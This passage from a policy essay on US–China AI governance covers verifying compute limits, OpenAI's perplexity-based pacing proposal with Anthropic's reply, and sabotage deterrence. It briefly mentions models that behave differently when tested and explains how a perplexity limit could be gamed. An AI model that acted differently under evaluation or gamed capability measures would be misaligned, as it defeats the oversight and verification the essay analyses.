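Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The warning was probably deliberate, because *Qiushi*'s website republished it on 27 November in an extract from the essay.

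Qing Yuan's essay in a party journal is not a government decision, and it also serves China's diplomacy. It blames "individual countries", plainly meaning the United States, for export controls and exclusive clubs that it says have destroyed trust and held up cooperation on military AI. It favours working through the United Nations and praises the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in 2026. Beijing could use the danger of AI to argue that it should get more chips.

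Even so, the essay weakens the claim that Chinese officials would never take loss of control seriously. In the moratorium model, C is how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be, and the party has now let its members read that it could be very bad. The essay doesn't show whether Xi would give up anything to avoid one.

### Russia's objection to new rules

Russia has resisted new limits on military AI more openly than China has. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, and only Belarus and North Korea joined Russia in voting against. Russia argues that the existing laws of war are enough. It wants any discussion to stay in a Geneva forum that works by consensus, where a single government can block a treaty. The United States has moved closer to Russia's position and voted against a similar resolution in a General Assembly committee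 in November 2025.

Russia's position fits its conduct in Ukraine, where its V2U drones have probably attacked without a human operator. Russia relies on such drones to get past jamming and would lose a lot by giving them up during the war.

Russia's refusal matters much less for an agreement on frontier models than for one on autonomous weapons. Russia isn't trying to build frontier models, so the United States and China could limit them without Russia's agreement. But they would find it hard to give up autonomous weapons while Russia was using them in Europe.

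### What inspectors could and could not check

The paper on the moratorium concedes that even a pause that served both countries' interests might fail if they could not verify it. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. How verifiable an agreement is depends on what it limits.

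| What the agreement limits | What inspectors could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Factory output, sales records, chips on site | Smuggled or stockpiled chips |
| Large data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, cooling | What the computers inside are doing |
| Size of training runs | Chip logs and saved copies of the model | Better algorithms that need less compute |
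| Dangerous abilities | Tests on models that developers declare | Undeclared models, or models that behave differently when tested |
| Autonomous weapons | Official policy, hardware, exercises | Software that removes the human operator |

Chips are the best place to start checking compliance because few factories can make them and developers need thousands at a time. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it is training. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to see whether they got the same snapshots. A developer that had trained a larger model than it declared would have trouble producing a matching record. The method works only if inspectors know where nearly all the chips are.

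The rivals might not agree on limits, because a site used for a large training run is easy to pass off as an ordinary data centre, even though it is hard to hide from a satellite. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations. An Nvidia H200 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at a precision that developers often use for training. If the chips averaged 40 per cent of that speed, a developer would need about 21,000 of them to finish a run of that size in 90 days. They would use about 30 megawatts, roughly as much as 25,000 American homes.

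The 50,000 or so chips that Nvidia could not at first find at Megaspeed would be enough for two such training runs at once. Inspectors with legal powers should be better at finding missing chips than a supplier checking its own customer, but a Chinese government that wanted to cheat could also hide them better than Megaspeed could.

Better algorithms make the problem worse each year. If they became three times as efficient, a developer could train an equally good model with 7,000 chips instead of 21,000. Any limit on compute would have to fall regularly, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

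Inspectors would also need access that neither government wants to give. American officials who worry about Chinese spies would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors. Inspection is difficult even between friendly companies in the same country. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI came close to an agreement earlier in the year to stress-test each other's publicly available models.

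The promise Bessent described would be the hardest to verify. It was clear that nobody was steering the V2U because it lacked the equipment for that. A drone with a radio link is harder to check, because its owner can have a human approve each strike during an inspection and then change the software the next day.

An agreement could still be worthwhile even if inspectors missed some violations, as long as they noticed a large one before it gave the cheater a decisive lead. An agreement to slow the largest training runs comes closest to meeting that condition, provided that a somewhat smaller secret project could not overtake everyone else.

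### The companies' proposals for pacing

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company could pass each one only after showing its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

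Companies can't keep to such limits without an agreed way to measure ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. Its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would require companies to show stronger safeguards before going below a set level.

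Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it changes smoothly as models improve, whereas many benchmarks become useless once models get nearly everything right. Developers can also calculate it before teaching a model to carry out tasks, which could provide an early warning.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That kind of training, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, can make it much better at hacking or research without making it any better at predicting text.

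Kaplan's objection is strong, because a limit on one kind of progress encourages companies to pursue another. They could also keep a model's perplexity score above the limit by making it worse at predicting unimportant text, such as old football reports, while leaving its programming skills intact. Testing models on a secret and varied set of texts would make that harder. Combining perplexity with tests of hacking and autonomous research would probably be safer than relying on either alone.

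Kaplan also wrote that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that recent gains in ability have come mainly from better algorithms. Both points complicate efforts to limit AI by counting chips, although he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Chinese developers could ignore an agreement among American companies. An agreement that included them would require the US and Chinese governments to trust the same measure of a model's capability. A Chinese company could report how well its model predicts agreed texts (its perplexity), but nobody could be sure that the company had tested its best model.

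### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

If the rivals can't verify an agreement, they might still restrain each other through threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival about to gain permanent dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project. Since each side would expect this, neither would try for such dominance.

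The saboteur could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, it could attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the building. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in roughly this position. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear what they would attack and how they would escalate, build large data centres away from cities, and allow more transparency about AI projects.

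The idea has a large advantage over a treaty in that neither side has to trust the other's promises. Unlike Aschenbrenner's plan, it also accounts for the likelihood that China would have to act if it believed the United States was about to dominate it permanently.

Nuclear deterrence, however, depends on events that are easy to detect. A missile launch is visible within minutes, while an AI project might cross the critical line through a new algorithm known to only a few dozen people. A government could attack too late, or attack a harmless project because its spies were wrong. The line itself is also unclear. American companies already use AI to help build their next models, and China has not treated that as a reason to attack.

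Sabotage might not work, either. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a cyberattack that crashed a run could set them back only a few hours. Bombing a data centre would do more lasting damage, but the owner might have other data centres and copies of the model elsewhere. Bombing would also mean attacking a nuclear power. The rival would know that few presidents would take that risk over a technology they only half believed in.

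Defenders of the idea can reply that even a moderate chance of losing its data centres might make a government hesitate to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on them. That is plausible for the largest sites, which take years to build and are impossible to hide. But the same fear gives a government good reason to spread its chips over many smaller sites, some of them underground, and to hide how far its research has got. Those measures would make any later agreement much harder to verify.
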